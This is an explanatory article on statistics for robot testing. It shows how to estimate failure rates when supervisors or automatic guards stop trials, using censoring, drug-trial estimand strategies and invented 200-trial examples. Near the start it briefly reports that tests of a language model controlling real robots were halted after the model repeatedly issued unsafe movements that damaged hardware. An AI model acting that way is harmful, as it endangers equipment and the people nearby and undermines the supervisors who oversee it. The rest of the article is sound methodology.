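# Estimating robot failure rates when a human stops the trial: counting interventions as failures, successes or censored trials

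## Why a trial stopped by a human has no known outcome

A robot's failure rate is the share of its attempts at a task that end badly, for example with a dropped part, a collision or an unfinished job. Engineers estimate it by having the robot attempt the same task many times under similar conditions and counting the failures. Each attempt is called a trial and has a fixed maximum length. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which describes open-source software for testing robots that run on language models, uses the word in nearly the same way. It defines a trial as a single execution of a task, and every task has a time budget.

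The time limit matters because "did not fail" is only true up to a particular time. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) reports 2,518 trials of learned control programs on low-cost robot arms, run without enforcing a standard limit for each task, so operators judged when each trial was over. If an arm fumbled for forty seconds, one operator might record a failure while a second operator gave it another half-minute.

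If every trial ran to its limit, estimating the failure rate would only require counting failures. But a physical robot can damage itself, its surroundings or a person, so somebody usually stands by to halt it, and some trials end early. In the real-robot experiments of *HazardArena* (2026), which tests how robots respond to dangerous instructions, a supervisor watches every trial with an emergency stop within reach, even though the experimenters use a soft mannequin in place of a baby and disconnect the power strip from the mains. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports tests in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model made by OpenAI, controlled real robots. The researchers halted the tests after the model repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged hardware, though nobody was hurt. They call the data collected by then a selective sample that cannot establish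 the model's general reliability.

Here, "stop" and "intervention" both mean any human takeover, emergency stop or automatic halt that ends the robot's own control of a trial. Automatic halts are common. For example, Leet and colleagues place software guards between the control program and the motors, and a guard can reject a movement and abort the trial.

How often stops happen depends on the robot. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, had four learned control programs move objects from one bin to another, with an operator who could intervene only with a safety stop. In his headline table, safety stops ended between 2.0% and 18.6% of a program's runs, but in his breakdown of failure modes the range is 0% to 12.2%. In both cases, stops ended at least 12% of the most-stopped program's runs, which is too many to ignore when the failure rate being estimated is only a few per cent.

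### One stopped trial

Suppose a robot arm is clearing cups from a table while a person works on the other side. Twenty seconds into the trial, the person reaches for a cup and the gripper swings towards the same spot. The operator presses the stop button, and the arm halts a few centimetres from the person's hand.

To prevent a collision, an operator has to stop the robot before the collision is certain, so the outcome of the trial is still open when they press stop. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the protective distance, the gap needed between a person and a robot for the robot to come to rest before they touch. In their example, the person moves at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1.0 metres per second and brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared. With a system reaction time of 0.2 seconds and an allowance of 0.33 metres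 for an outstretched limb and sensor error, the distance is 1.90 metres. Each further tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. Hands and grippers over a table often move more slowly, but an operator needs longer than 0.2 seconds to see, decide and press.

The robot had not failed by second 20, when the trial stopped, but nobody knows whether it would have failed by second 60. The person might have pulled back, the control program might have steered around the hand when the next camera image came in, or the gripper might have closed on two fingers. People can argue from a video about which was most likely, but the video cannot show what would have happened.

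The operator also cannot resume the trial after stopping it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a design in which a humanoid that receives a stop command comes to a balanced standstill and is not allowed to move again until someone acknowledges a manual reset. By then the hand has gone and the cup has moved, so what follows is a new trial.

Sometimes even the reason for the stop is unknown. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) covers cars with driver assistance, where the logged event is the moment the assistance switched off. A driver's input, a cancellation or an exit by the system itself can precede that moment, and the timing of the inputs does not always identify the cause.

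Medical statisticians use an imaginary study to describe the missing outcome. *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) describes a trial in which every patient's outcome is eventually known, even if the patient moves house or stops answering the telephone. The robot equivalent is the same set of trials with no human to stop them. This experiment is clearly defined, but no responsible laboratory would run it with a robot near people.

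### An invented set of 200 trials

Methods for handling stops are easier to compare when the missing outcomes are known. Real data never include those outcomes, so the data set here is invented. In it, a robot attempts a task 200 times, and each trial lasts at most 60 seconds. The evaluator sees the following.

| Second | What happens | Trials still running just before |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 failures | 200 |
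| 20 | 15 stops | 198 |
| 35 | 1 failure | 183 |
| 40 | 10 stops | 182 |
| 50 | 1 failure | 172 |
| 60 | 171 trials reach the limit without failing | 171 |

That makes 4 failures, 25 stops and 171 completed trials. The evaluator cannot see that 20 of the 200 trials would have failed without a supervisor, a rate of 10%. The supervisor stopped 16 of those 20 in time, and also stopped 9 of the 180 trials that would have ended well. The evaluator cannot tell these two kinds of stop apart. The split is known here only because the numbers are invented.

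### Censoring, hazard and the survival curve

Medicine has long had the same problem. If a cancer trial ends or a patient moves away while the patient is still alive, the date of death stays unknown. According to *Surrogate-powered Causal Inference with Censored Outcomes* (2026), reviews find that 30–40% of patients enrolled in cancer trials leave observation this way before their survival outcome appears. Such an observation is right-censored, meaning that the event had not happened when observation ended and nothing is known after that. It still carries information, since the patient survived at least that long.

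The notation is short. Let $T$ be the time at which the event would happen and $C$ the time at which observation would break off. As *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) sets it out, the statistician sees only the earlier of the two,

$$Y = \min(T, C),$$

together with an indicator $\Delta$ that equals 1 if the event came first and 0 if the censoring did. The trial with the cup has $Y = 20$ and $\Delta = 0$. A trial that fails at second 35 has $Y = 35$ and $\Delta = 1$.

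Censoring complicates an estimate only when it happens before the end of the period being estimated. In the same paper's medical data, no patient is censored before month 28, so estimating survival to month 28 needs no special method, but estimating survival to month 60 does. In the invented trials, the first stop comes at second 20, so the share that fail within 15 seconds is 2 in 200, or 1%. The 171 completed trials are also technically censored, at second 60, but this doesn't affect estimates of failure within the first 60 seconds.

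Evaluators can also measure the time to success. Arkhangelskiy times how long a robot takes to place each object correctly. If time runs out, he treats the attempt as right-censored because the robot was still working when observation ended. But he treats an attempt that triggers a safety stop as a failure that more time would not have fixed. This is a decision about an outcome nobody saw, and evaluators have to make some such decision for every stop.

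The risk set at a given second consists of the trials that are still running and have not failed just before that second. In *OSCAR* (2026), a robot whose path is blocked records how long the obstacle takes to clear. If the robot stops waiting and takes another route, that observation stays in the risk set until the time the robot last saw the obstacle, then leaves without counting as a clearance. A trial stopped by a human leaves the risk set in the same way, without counting as a failure. In the invented example, the risk set at second 35 has 183 trials, which is the original 200 minus 2 failures and 15 stops.

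The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next instant in a trial that is still running. If time is divided into short intervals, the hazard is the probability that the event happens in an interval, given that it has not happened earlier. For example, if 183 trials are still running at second 35 and one fails in that second, the estimated hazard is about 0.5%.

The survival curve $S(t) = P(T > t)$ gives the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$. It starts at 1 and never rises, and it falls steeply where the hazard is high. The event can be of any kind, and in robot trials "survival" means not having failed yet. With discrete time steps, $S(t)$ is the product of one minus the hazard at each step up to $t$.

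### Why supervisors' stops are informative

Estimating a hazard from the risk set assumes that the trials still running are representative of those that were censored. Censoring is independent if, among the trials running at a given second, those censored then would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continue. It is informative if the two groups would have failed at different rates, because censoring is more likely, or less likely, when a failure is near.

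The cause of a stop usually determines whether it can be treated as independent censoring. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists four triggers for an emergency stop: a person entering the robot's space, a system fault, a lost connection and an operator's direct decision. A lost connection probably has little to do with whether the gripper was about to drop something, so it comes close to independent censoring. A person entering the space is harder to classify because the answer depends on which failure is being measured. The intrusion may be irrelevant to dropping a cup, but if the failure of interest is hitting somebody, it happens just when the hazard is high.

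An operator's decision to stop a trial is much more clearly related to failure, because operators stop a robot when something looks wrong, and failure is then more likely. Kang and Seo (2026) studied this in *CUSP* with a wheeled robot driving off-road, where interventions were far more common than failures. In their account, the human judges the driving to be unsafe early on but typically takes over only when failure is clearly near. If so, the stop comes just before the robot would have failed, and the censoring is far from independent.

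Kang and Seo had three annotators rewatch the video from before each intervention and mark the first frame at which carrying on would lead the robot into the hazard. They then trained an alarm on those marks and tried it at five new sites. It caught 85 of 142 events, 64 of them more than two seconds before the human took over, so in many cases the camera image showed signs of danger before anybody touched the controls. But the annotators knew that an intervention was coming, and nobody let the robot drive on, so the marks show only what people judged to be dangerous. It is unknown how many of the 142 events would have ended in a rollover or a stuck robot.

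In the invented data, 16 of the 25 trials that the supervisor stopped would have failed (64%), while 4 of the 175 left alone failed (2.3%). Even with nine needless stops, a stopped trial was about 28 times as likely to be a failing one. Applying the failure rate of the uninterrupted trials to the stopped ones would therefore greatly underestimate how many of them would have failed.

Good experimental practice removes only part of the dependence between stops and failures. Arkhangelskiy kept the operator from knowing which control program was running, so a low opinion of one program could not prompt extra stops, but the operator could still see the arm. A slippery object also makes a drop more likely and the operator more nervous, just as a patient's age, or the rate at which a tumour's cells divide, may predict both survival and censoring. Stops depend on the operator's temperament too, so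 a timid supervisor and a bold one will stop the same robot a different number of times. Yang and colleagues warn that low intervention rates do not by themselves demonstrate safety.

### Early and late stops

The stop in the cup example was an early stop, meaning that it came before any failure. An early stop may have prevented a failure or may have been needless, and a crude stopping rule can cause many needless stops. For *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), engineers recorded a robot building ten motors with workers nearby and replayed the recording under a common industrial rule, which halts the robot whenever a sensor detects anything within 0.2 metres of the table. Production time rose by 23%. Such caution is justified, but most people and objects that come near a table are not about to be hit.

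A late stop comes after a failure has begun and cuts short its consequences. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of extra robotic limbs working close to a person's body, the experimenters stopped a trial at once if the limb made unexpected contact with the body or the surroundings. There the failure itself is not in doubt, because the contact took place. What nobody learns is how hard the limb would have gone on to press, or for how long. (The experimenters then reran the trial and kept only the error-free repetition, so a failure rate computed from the trials they kept would miss these contacts altogether.)

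When a supervisor stops trials early, the failure count can be too high, because some of those trials would have ended well. Stopping late can make a failure look milder than it would have been without the supervisor.

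## Deciding which failure rate is wanted and what to record at each stop

Whether a failure count is too high or too low depends on which rate is wanted. People who test robots under supervision may want any of three rates, which differ widely in the invented 200 trials.

The unassisted failure rate is the share of trials that would fail within the trial length if nobody stepped in. In the invented data it is 20 in 200, or 10%. A company that plans to run the robot without a supervisor needs this rate, because nobody will be there to catch failures like the 16 that the supervisor caught.

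The supervised failure rate is the share of trials that end in failure with the supervisor doing their job, here 4 in 200, or 2%. A laboratory deciding whether to continue supervised testing needs this rate because it covers the failures that will affect people and equipment in the room. The rate depends on the supervisor as well as the robot, so it will probably rise towards 10% if the same person has to watch six robots at once, even though the robots are no worse.

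The intervention rate measures the supervisor's workload. Here it is 25 in 200, or 12.5%, but a manager planning staff needs it per hour. The 200 trials add up to 11,075 seconds of running (a little over three hours), so the supervisor stepped in about once every seven minutes. If clearing up after each stop takes three minutes, the 25 stops add 75 minutes of work.

Two numbers describe the supervisor. The catch rate $s$ is the share of trials that would have failed that the supervisor stops in time, and the needless-stop rate $f$ is the share of trials that would have ended well that the supervisor stops anyway. If $p$ is the unassisted failure rate and all stops are early, then

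$$\text{supervised failure rate} = p(1-s), \qquad \text{intervention rate} = ps + (1-p)f.$$

In the invented data, $p = 0.1$, $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, so 2% of trials end in failure and 12.5% in an intervention. A more relaxed supervisor, who caught only half of the coming failures and needlessly stopped 1% of the other trials, would intervene in 5.9% of trials and let 5% end in failure. The robot would seem to need less help, but $p$, its failure rate without interventions, would still be 10%.

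### How drug regulators handled rescue medication

Drug trials have a similar difficulty. If a patient gets worse, the doctor may give an additional drug, known as rescue medication, and from then on nobody can see how the patient would have done without it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines, addressed this in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an addition to guideline E9 that is usually cited as E9(R1). Under the addendum, investigators first define the estimand, the exact quantity they want to know, and only then choose a method for estimating it.

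Rescue medication is an intercurrent event, something that happens after treatment starts and changes how to read a measurement or whether the measurement exists. A supervisor's stop fits this definition well. ICH distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. If a camera's memory card fills up halfway through a robot trial, the outcome still happened and only the record is missing. After a stop, the evaluator has to decide which outcome the question is about.

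ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Its examples are mostly about whether a drug works, but *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) applies the same strategies to side effects, which are more like robot failures. The following rules adapt the strategies to robot stops.

| Strategy | What it measures for a robot | Rule for a stopped trial | Assumption about the unseen ending |
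|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Failing or needing a stop | Count it as a failure | None |
| Treatment policy | Failing with the supervisor at work | Ignore the stop and score how the trial ended | None, if the trial has an ending to score |
| Hypothetical | Failing with no supervisor | Censor it at the stop, or estimate the ending | Yes, and nobody can test it |
| While on treatment | Failing while the robot runs on its own | Use only the time before the stop | None for that time, but yes for anything later |
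| Principal stratum | Failing in trials that would never need a stop | Leave it out, along with any other trial that might have needed a stop | Yes, and nobody can test it |

ICH illustrates the composite strategy with a patient who stops taking a drug because it is toxic, which investigators can count as a treatment failure. Robot researchers often do the same. In *PEAfowl* (2026), which tests two-armed manipulation, a trial counts as a failure if the robot needs manual correction. In *EndoRSI* (2026), which tests an endoscope robot on a silicone model, the operator records emergency stops and ordinary failures under separate letters, although both count as unsuccessful. Recording them separately is better practice because a reader who disagrees with counting stops as failures can recalculate the rate. The composite strategy doesn't require guessing how a stopped trial would have ended,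 but the resulting rate is hard to interpret. It adds the intervention rate to the supervised failure rate, so it counts the supervisor's needless stops as robot failures.

Under the treatment policy strategy, investigators use the patient's final measurement whether or not the patient took rescue medication. The clearest robot equivalent is a trial that continues after a human helps. In *WildOS* (2026), a robot searches for objects outdoors, and if it gets stuck, an operator takes control, drives it about five metres and hands control back. The reported time and distance include the assisted stretch, so they describe the robot's performance with occasional human help.

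ICH warns that this strategy does not work for terminal events such as death, because no later measurement exists. Whether an emergency stop that ends the trial is terminal in this sense depends on the definition of failure. If failure means hitting somebody, an arm that halts safely at second 20 cannot do so in the remaining 40 seconds, so the trial ended without a failure. If failure means leaving the job unfinished, the trial failed. *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Fang and Jin, 2025) adds a sixth strategy for terminal events, the competing-risk strategy, in which a patient who dies of another cause counts as never having had the event under study. If failure means a collision or a drop, the same rule gives the supervised failure rate of 2% in the invented data.

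### Asking what would have happened without the stop

The hypothetical strategy is the one that matches the unassisted failure rate. In ICH's own example, which is close to the robot case, doctors must make additional medication available for ethical reasons, but regulators may still want to know how patients would have done if it had not been available. ICH also points out that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the drug is unavailable or that the patient happens not to need it. "If nobody stops the robot" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the robot has no supervisor or that it never alarms one. The unassisted failure rate uses the first meaning.

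For time-to-event data, Fang and Jin treat the hypothetical strategy as equivalent to censoring at the intercurrent event. According to *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (2025), researchers who censored this way may have inadvertently estimated a hypothetical effect. Someone who censors robot trials at each stop is likewise estimating the unassisted failure rate, even if unintentionally. They are also assuming that the censoring is independent, which they cannot check from the data.

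Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, are sceptical of such estimands for two reasons. First, the estimands have little practical relevance, because nobody withholds an available rescue drug from patients. This matters less for robots, because companies do want to remove supervisors. Second, to estimate what would have happened to patients who stopped a treatment, analysts need similar patients who continued it, and this generally becomes impossible when nearly everyone who does badly stops. A good supervisor creates the same problem for robots. If they press the button every time the gripper heads for a hand, no uninterrupted trial will show how such an approach ends.

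The while-on-treatment strategy avoids the question by using only what happened before the intercurrent event. In the invented data, the robot failed 4 times in 11,075 seconds of running on its own, or about 1.3 times per hour. This rate correctly describes those three hours, but it is less useful for comparing robots, because a robot that supervisors usually stop at second 10 rarely reaches the difficult part of the task at second 50. Hernán and colleagues object that the strategy specifies what to do with the data but leaves unclear what the result estimates. An evaluator who uses the rate of 1.3 to predict how often the robot would fail without a supervisor is again relying on the assumption behind censoring.

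The principal stratum strategy restricts the question to a subgroup defined by what would happen to its members, such as patients who would tolerate the drug. For a robot, this could be the arrangements of cups in which no supervisor would ever need to step in. Removing the 25 stopped trials leaves the 175 that one supervisor happened not to stop on one occasion, which is a different group, and ICH warns against confusing the two. A company also could not use the subgroup's failure rate, because it cannot tell in advance which arrangements belong to the subgroup.

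A robot trial often calls for different strategies for different kinds of stop. Suppose a company wants to remove the human supervisor but keep the software guard that halts the arm when a movement exceeds its limits. The guard will still halt the arm after the supervisor has gone, so its halts are outcomes of the system, and the company can count them as failures if they leave the job unfinished. Only the human's stops require the hypothetical strategy. Similarly, Hernán and colleagues point out that a patient who stops taking a drug because of serious side effects, as the protocol allows, has followed the protocol, whereas one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. They recommend writing the full protocol of the ideal trial first, because investigators can't otherwise tell which events need special handling.

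### The record to keep for each stop

Evaluators often need more than one of the rates, and may be asked for another after the trials end. ICH states that if the strategy depends on the reason, magnitude or timing of an event, investigators should record that information accurately. For robot stops, seven fields are enough for most purposes. The middle column shows invented entries for the cup-clearing trial.

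| Field | Example entry | What the evaluator cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of first human input, and time control changed | Button at 20.0 s, motors halted at 20.2 s | Tell whether the failure or the human came first |
| Who or what triggered the stop | Operator 2, by button | Separate the supervisor's stops from the guard's, or compare supervisors |
| Stated reason | Gripper heading for a hand | Estimate a rate for one type of failure, or treat lost connections as independent censoring |
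| Whether failure had already begun | No | Separate early stops from late ones |
| Robot's state | Joint readings, commands and video up to the stop | Compare the trial with similar moments in other trials |
| Whether the stop itself caused harm | No, the cup stayed in the gripper | Calculate the supervised failure rate correctly |
| Whether the trial resumed | No | Separate the robot's own successes from assisted ones |

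The first row lists two times because humans often act before the log shows a change of control. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, this was true of 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. Suppose an operator grabs a robot's arm at second 20.0, the cup it is holding falls at second 20.4 and the controller logs the handover at second 20.8. An evaluator who had only the handover time would conclude that the robot dropped the cup by itself.

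A log can record some fields automatically. In *Recova* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from failed manipulation, the session log stores which controller was acting, along with episode boundaries, outcomes and timestamps. The operator has to fill in other fields. For example, the control software in *EndoRSI* sets the motors to zero when a trial exceeds a time threshold, but it does not label the trial as a failure or an emergency stop. The recorded reason should also be specific. ICH gives the example of a patient listed as "loss to follow-up" who had actually quit because the drug was not working. "Safety stop" can be just as vague, since it could mean an imminent collision or a visitor at the door.

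The evaluator needs the robot's state throughout every trial, including those that nobody stopped, because estimating how a stopped trial would have ended requires comparing it with similar moments in trials that continued. If full logs are unavailable, a simple grade of how far the robot got is still useful. For a robot arm that moves a chess king, the evaluator in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) records the highest milestone reached, from never touching the piece to placing it entirely inside the target square. This grade would at least distinguish a trial stopped after the king was lifted from one in which the gripper never reached it.

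A stop can also cause a failure. Cutting power to a gripper may release its load, and a walking robot may fall over if its motors lose power. Suppose that 3 of the 25 stops in the invented data had made the arm drop something. The supervised failure rate would rise from 2% (4 in 200) to 3.5% (7 in 200), because the drops would have happened under supervision. The unassisted failure rate would stay at 10%, because without a supervisor there would have been no stop to cause them. Those three trials would still be censored for the unassisted rate, since nobody saw how they would have ended without the stop. If the log records only "stopped, object dropped", the evaluator cannot tell whether the drop came before the stop or because of it.

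Finally, the evaluator needs to know whether the trial resumed and what the human did during the pause. In the robot tests of *RegHarness* (2026), the operator can reset the scene by hand if a problem arises, and the robot can retry a failed step up to three times. If the log omits the resets, a success after two resets looks the same as a success on the first attempt. Even if a resumed trial ends well, the stop may have been necessary, because the person may have moved their hand out of the way during the pause.

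### Fixing the rules before the trials

People watching the same trial can disagree about whether it succeeded. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers watching called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed success criteria in advance and that someone else score the trials, since a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

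Stopped trials leave more room for disagreement than completed ones because nobody sees how they would have ended. An evaluator who picks the scoring rule after seeing the results can favour their own robot, even unintentionally. They can also rerun a stopped trial that seemed unlucky. The chess protocol prevents such reruns by never discarding a failed trial and allowing a repeat only for a fault in the setup, such as a king on the wrong square.

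The rules for stopping need the same treatment. *WildOS* counts a robot as stuck when it has made no progress towards the goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius. Danger is harder to define in advance, and no rule should make a supervisor hesitate to press the button. A workable rule lists situations in which the supervisor must stop the robot and leaves them free to stop it in any other. The rule should also specify when to abandon a whole series of trials. *EndoRSI* halted one configuration after 16 consecutive emergency stops, while the others had 21 attempts each. Safety justified this, but evaluators who end a series whenever the results look bad enough will tend to overestimate the failure rate.

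It is less clear how many kinds of stop the rules should list. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of questions from people who apply E9(R1), reports no consensus on whether to select intercurrent events by how often they are likely to happen or by how much they matter. For robots, a default rule for unlisted stops solves most of the problem if the evaluator also writes it before the trials.

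The supervisor should not know which control program is running. Suppose a laboratory tests two identical programs, each with an unassisted failure rate of 10%, and the supervisor trusts the first. If they watch it like the relaxed supervisor described earlier, 5.9% of its trials end in a stop and 5% in failure. If they watch the second as closely as in the invented data, 12.5% end in a stop and 2% in failure. The trusted program then looks better if stops are counted as failures, but worse if they are not. Blinding the supervisor, as Arkhangelskiy also did with his operators, removes this effect unless the supervisor can recognise a program from the way it moves.

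Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the programs within one session, so that changes in the room affect them all. Their shirt-folding program succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four starting positions, but in none of 8 trials from the same positions after somebody reorganised the laboratory. If a second program had run only after the reorganisation, the effect of the change could have been mistaken for a difference between the programs. A supervisor who saw more trouble would probably also have stopped the second program more often.

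## Counting stops as failures, as successes or not at all

The simplest approach is to treat all stopped trials alike, by counting them all as failures, counting them all as successes, or dropping them all and computing the rate from the rest. In the invented data, these rules give failure rates of 29 in 200 (14.5%), 4 in 200 (2.0%) and 4 in 175 (2.3%). The unassisted failure rate is 10%, so the first estimate is too high and the other two are too low by a factor of more than four.

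Sorting the trials by what would have happened without a supervisor makes the reason easier to see. As before, $p$ is the unassisted failure rate, $s$ is the catch rate, $f$ is the needless-stop rate, and all stops are early.

| Without a supervisor, the trial would | The supervisor | Share of trials | Invented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Lets it run | $p(1-s)$ | 4 |
| Fail | Stops it | $ps$ | 16 |
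| End well | Stops it | $(1-p)f$ | 9 |
| End well | Lets it run | $(1-p)(1-f)$ | 171 |

The evaluator sees the 16 prevented failures and the 9 needless stops only as a single pile of 25.

### What each rule estimates

Counting stops as failures puts the whole pile on top of the failures that the supervisor missed:

$$p(1-s) + ps + (1-p)f = p + (1-p)f.$$

When stops count as failures, the catch rate cancels, because a trial that would have failed counts as a failure whether or not the supervisor caught it. The estimate is too high by $(1-p)f$, the share of all trials that the supervisor stopped needlessly, which is 9 in 200 here, or 4.5 percentage points. The estimate is therefore never below the share of trials that would have failed, and equals that share only if the supervisor never stops a trial needlessly.

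Counting stops as successes leaves only the failures that nobody prevented, $p(1-s)$. Needless stops don't affect the estimate, since those trials would have succeeded anyway. But every prevented failure counts as a success, so the estimate is lower than the robot's unsupervised failure rate by $ps$, which is 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. The result is correct as the supervised failure rate, but not as the rate for the robot on its own.

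Dropping the stopped trials leaves the same failures in the numerator but shrinks the denominator to the trials that ran to an end:

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1 - ps - (1-p)f}.$$

This equals $p$ only when $s = f$. The odds of failure, meaning failures divided by trials that end well, make this plainer. Among the remaining trials the odds are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f},$$

so dropping the stops multiplies the true odds by $(1-s)/(1-f)$. If the supervisor is more likely to stop a trial that would fail than one that would end well ($s > f$), the multiplier is below 1 and the estimate is too low. If $s < f$, it is too high. In the invented data the multiplier is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, which turns true odds of 20 to 180 into 4 to 171.

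These statements describe long-run averages, or the failure rate a given sample would have had if nobody had stopped a trial. Under any rule, the estimate from a small sample can differ from $p$ by chance. With $p = 10\%$, some sets of 200 trials will contain 14 that would fail and others 26.

Leaving stopped trials out of the count is nearly right for some stops. Suppose that 20 of 200 trials would fail if none were stopped, and that the only stops come from a network link that fails before the robot moves, in one trial out of ten. On average, the link stops 2 of the 20 trials that would fail and 18 of the 180 that would succeed. That leaves 18 failures in 180 trials, or 10%, the same rate as 20 in 200.

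The timing of the link failure matters, though. Suppose the link fails at second 40 in one out of ten of the trials still running, and half of the 20 robot failures happen before then. The link then cuts off only 1 trial that would fail, along with 18 that would end well. The evaluator sees 19 failures in 181 trials, or 10.5% instead of 10%. The link fails independently of the robot's behaviour, but $s$ is 5% and $f$ is 10% because a trial that fails early has less time in which to be cut off. Survival curves remove this small bias by using the time of each stop, but they do much less to correct the bias from a supervisor who stops trials because they are going badly.

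### What an evaluator has to believe

All three rules are special cases of one formula. Let $k$ be the number of failures, $m$ the number of stops and $n$ the number of trials, and let $q$ be the share of stopped trials that would have failed. Then the share of the sample that would have failed is

$$\frac{k + qm}{n}.$$

Counting stops as failures means setting $q = 1$, and counting them as successes means setting $q = 0$. Dropping them is the same as setting $q$ to the failure rate of the trials that nobody stopped, which is 2.3% in the invented data. The true value of $q$ in that data is 64% (16 in 25), far from the value each rule gives.

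Each choice of $q$ also implies something about the supervisor. The next table shows what $p$, $s$ and $f$ must have been for each rule to be right, given the same observations (4 failures, 25 stops, 171 completed trials).

| Rule that would be right | Unassisted failure rate | Catch rate | Needless-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops are successes | 2.0% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Stops are dropped | 2.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
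| None (the truth in the invented data) | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| Stops are failures | 14.5% | 86% | 0% |

Counting the stops as successes gives a 2% failure rate, which is implausible for the unsupervised robot because it assumes that the supervisor stepped in 25 times and never prevented a failure. Dropping the stops assumes that the supervisor did no better than chance at choosing which trials to stop. Counting them as failures assumes that the supervisor never stopped a trial needlessly, which is also unlikely, but less so, at least if stops are rare and the danger is easy to see.

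The table also shows why no formula can recover the failure rate from the counts alone. The counts give two shares, one for failures and one for stops, but there are three unknowns, because the failure rate and the supervisor's two rates are all unknown. Knowing either of the supervisor's rates would be enough to calculate the failure rate. For example, if the evaluator knew that $s$ was 80%, they could divide the 2% of observed failures by the 20% that the supervisor misses and get 10%. But $s$ can't be calculated from the counts, so it has to be estimated another way, for example by having people or simulators judge how the stopped trials would have ended.

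Without such evidence, the evaluator can still ask which of the two extreme rules has the smaller error. Counting stops as failures overcounts failures by the number of needless stops, and counting them as successes undercounts failures by the number of prevented failures. Counting stops as failures is therefore more accurate when fewer than half of the stops were needless, as in the invented data, where 9 of 25 were.

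The answer tends to change as robots improve. Take a robot with $p = 1\%$ and the same supervisor, who still catches 80% of coming failures and needlessly stops 5% of the other trials. Counting stops as failures now gives 5.95%, about six times the true rate, and needless stops account for 4.95 of those percentage points. Counting them as successes gives 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. As the robot improves further, the first estimate depends more and more on how often the supervisor stops trials needlessly.

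### A nervous supervisor and sudden failures

In the original example the supervisor is good at the job, partly because the failures are easy to see coming. A second invented robot has the same unassisted failure rate of 10%, but its suction cup lets go without warning. The supervisor rarely has time to react, so the catch rate is only 10%. The arm also moves fast and swings close to other objects on its good runs, which frightens the supervisor into stopping many of those runs, for a needless-stop rate of 30%.

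The supervisor stops 2 of the 20 trials that would fail and 54 of the 180 that would succeed. The evaluator sees 18 failures, 56 stops and 126 successes. Counting stops as failures gives 74 in 200, or 37%. Counting them as successes gives 18 in 200, or 9%, which is now the closest of the three to the true rate of 10%. Dropping them gives 18 in 144, or 12.5%, which is too high, whereas dropping them in the original example gave a rate that was much too low.

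A third invented robot has a higher unassisted failure rate than both, at 20%, but its gripper drifts off target for several seconds before anything falls. A calm supervisor therefore stops 36 of the 40 trials that would fail and only 4 of the 160 that would succeed.

| | Robot 1: visible failures | Robot 2: sudden failures, nervous supervisor | Robot 3: slow failures, calm supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
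| Unassisted failure rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Failures, stops, completed trials | 4, 25, 171 | 18, 56, 126 | 4, 40, 156 |
| Stops as failures | 14.5% | 37% | 22% |
| Stops as successes | 2% | 9% | 2% |
| Stops dropped | 2.3% | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Without a supervisor, Robots 1 and 2 fail equally often, but all three rules give Robot 2 an estimated failure rate at least two and a half times Robot 1's. Robot 3 fails twice as often as Robot 2, yet its estimated failure rate is lower under every rule. Somebody using these estimates to choose a robot to run without a supervisor would wrongly choose Robot 3 over Robot 2, and the agreement among the rules would make them more confident in that choice.

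This problem can arise even when the supervisor is careful, because a person watching a fast arm has good reason to press the button early. Blinding the supervisor would not help, since the stops respond to what the arm does. Yang and colleagues point to a similar problem with self-driving cars, where records of disengagements (when a person takes over from automatic control) vary with reporting practice and operating conditions.

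Scoring all robots by the same rule therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the robots can still differ in how they fail and in who was watching them.

### The completion range

Since $q$ must lie between 0 and 1, the formula $(k + qm)/n$ also gives limits. If every stopped trial had run to its end, the share of failures in the sample would have fallen somewhere in

$$\left[\frac{k}{n},\ \frac{k+m}{n}\right].$$

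Yang and colleagues' completion range runs from the failure rate with stops counted as successes to the rate with stops counted as failures. It is 2% to 14.5% for the first invented robot, 9% to 37% for the second and 2% to 22% for the third. Each range contains the true rate, but the three overlap too much to rank the robots.

Yang and colleagues ask the evaluator to first define the outcome as a yes-or-no event within a set trial length, for a named version of the robot, with no protective intervention. Then $k$ is the number of trials known to have ended badly, and $m$ is the number whose outcome is unknown after an intervention. No trial may appear in both counts, and every other trial must be known to have ended well. If nobody inspected the parts after the 171 completed trials, some of them may have hidden failures, and then 14.5% is no longer an upper limit.

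The width of the range, $m/n$, often equals the intervention rate, but not always. If the supervisor of the first robot had also pressed the button after each of the 4 failures, there would have been 29 interventions, a rate of 14.5%. Only 25 trials would have had an unknown outcome, so the width would still be 12.5 percentage points. For the failure rate, a trial stopped after it has failed belongs in $k$.

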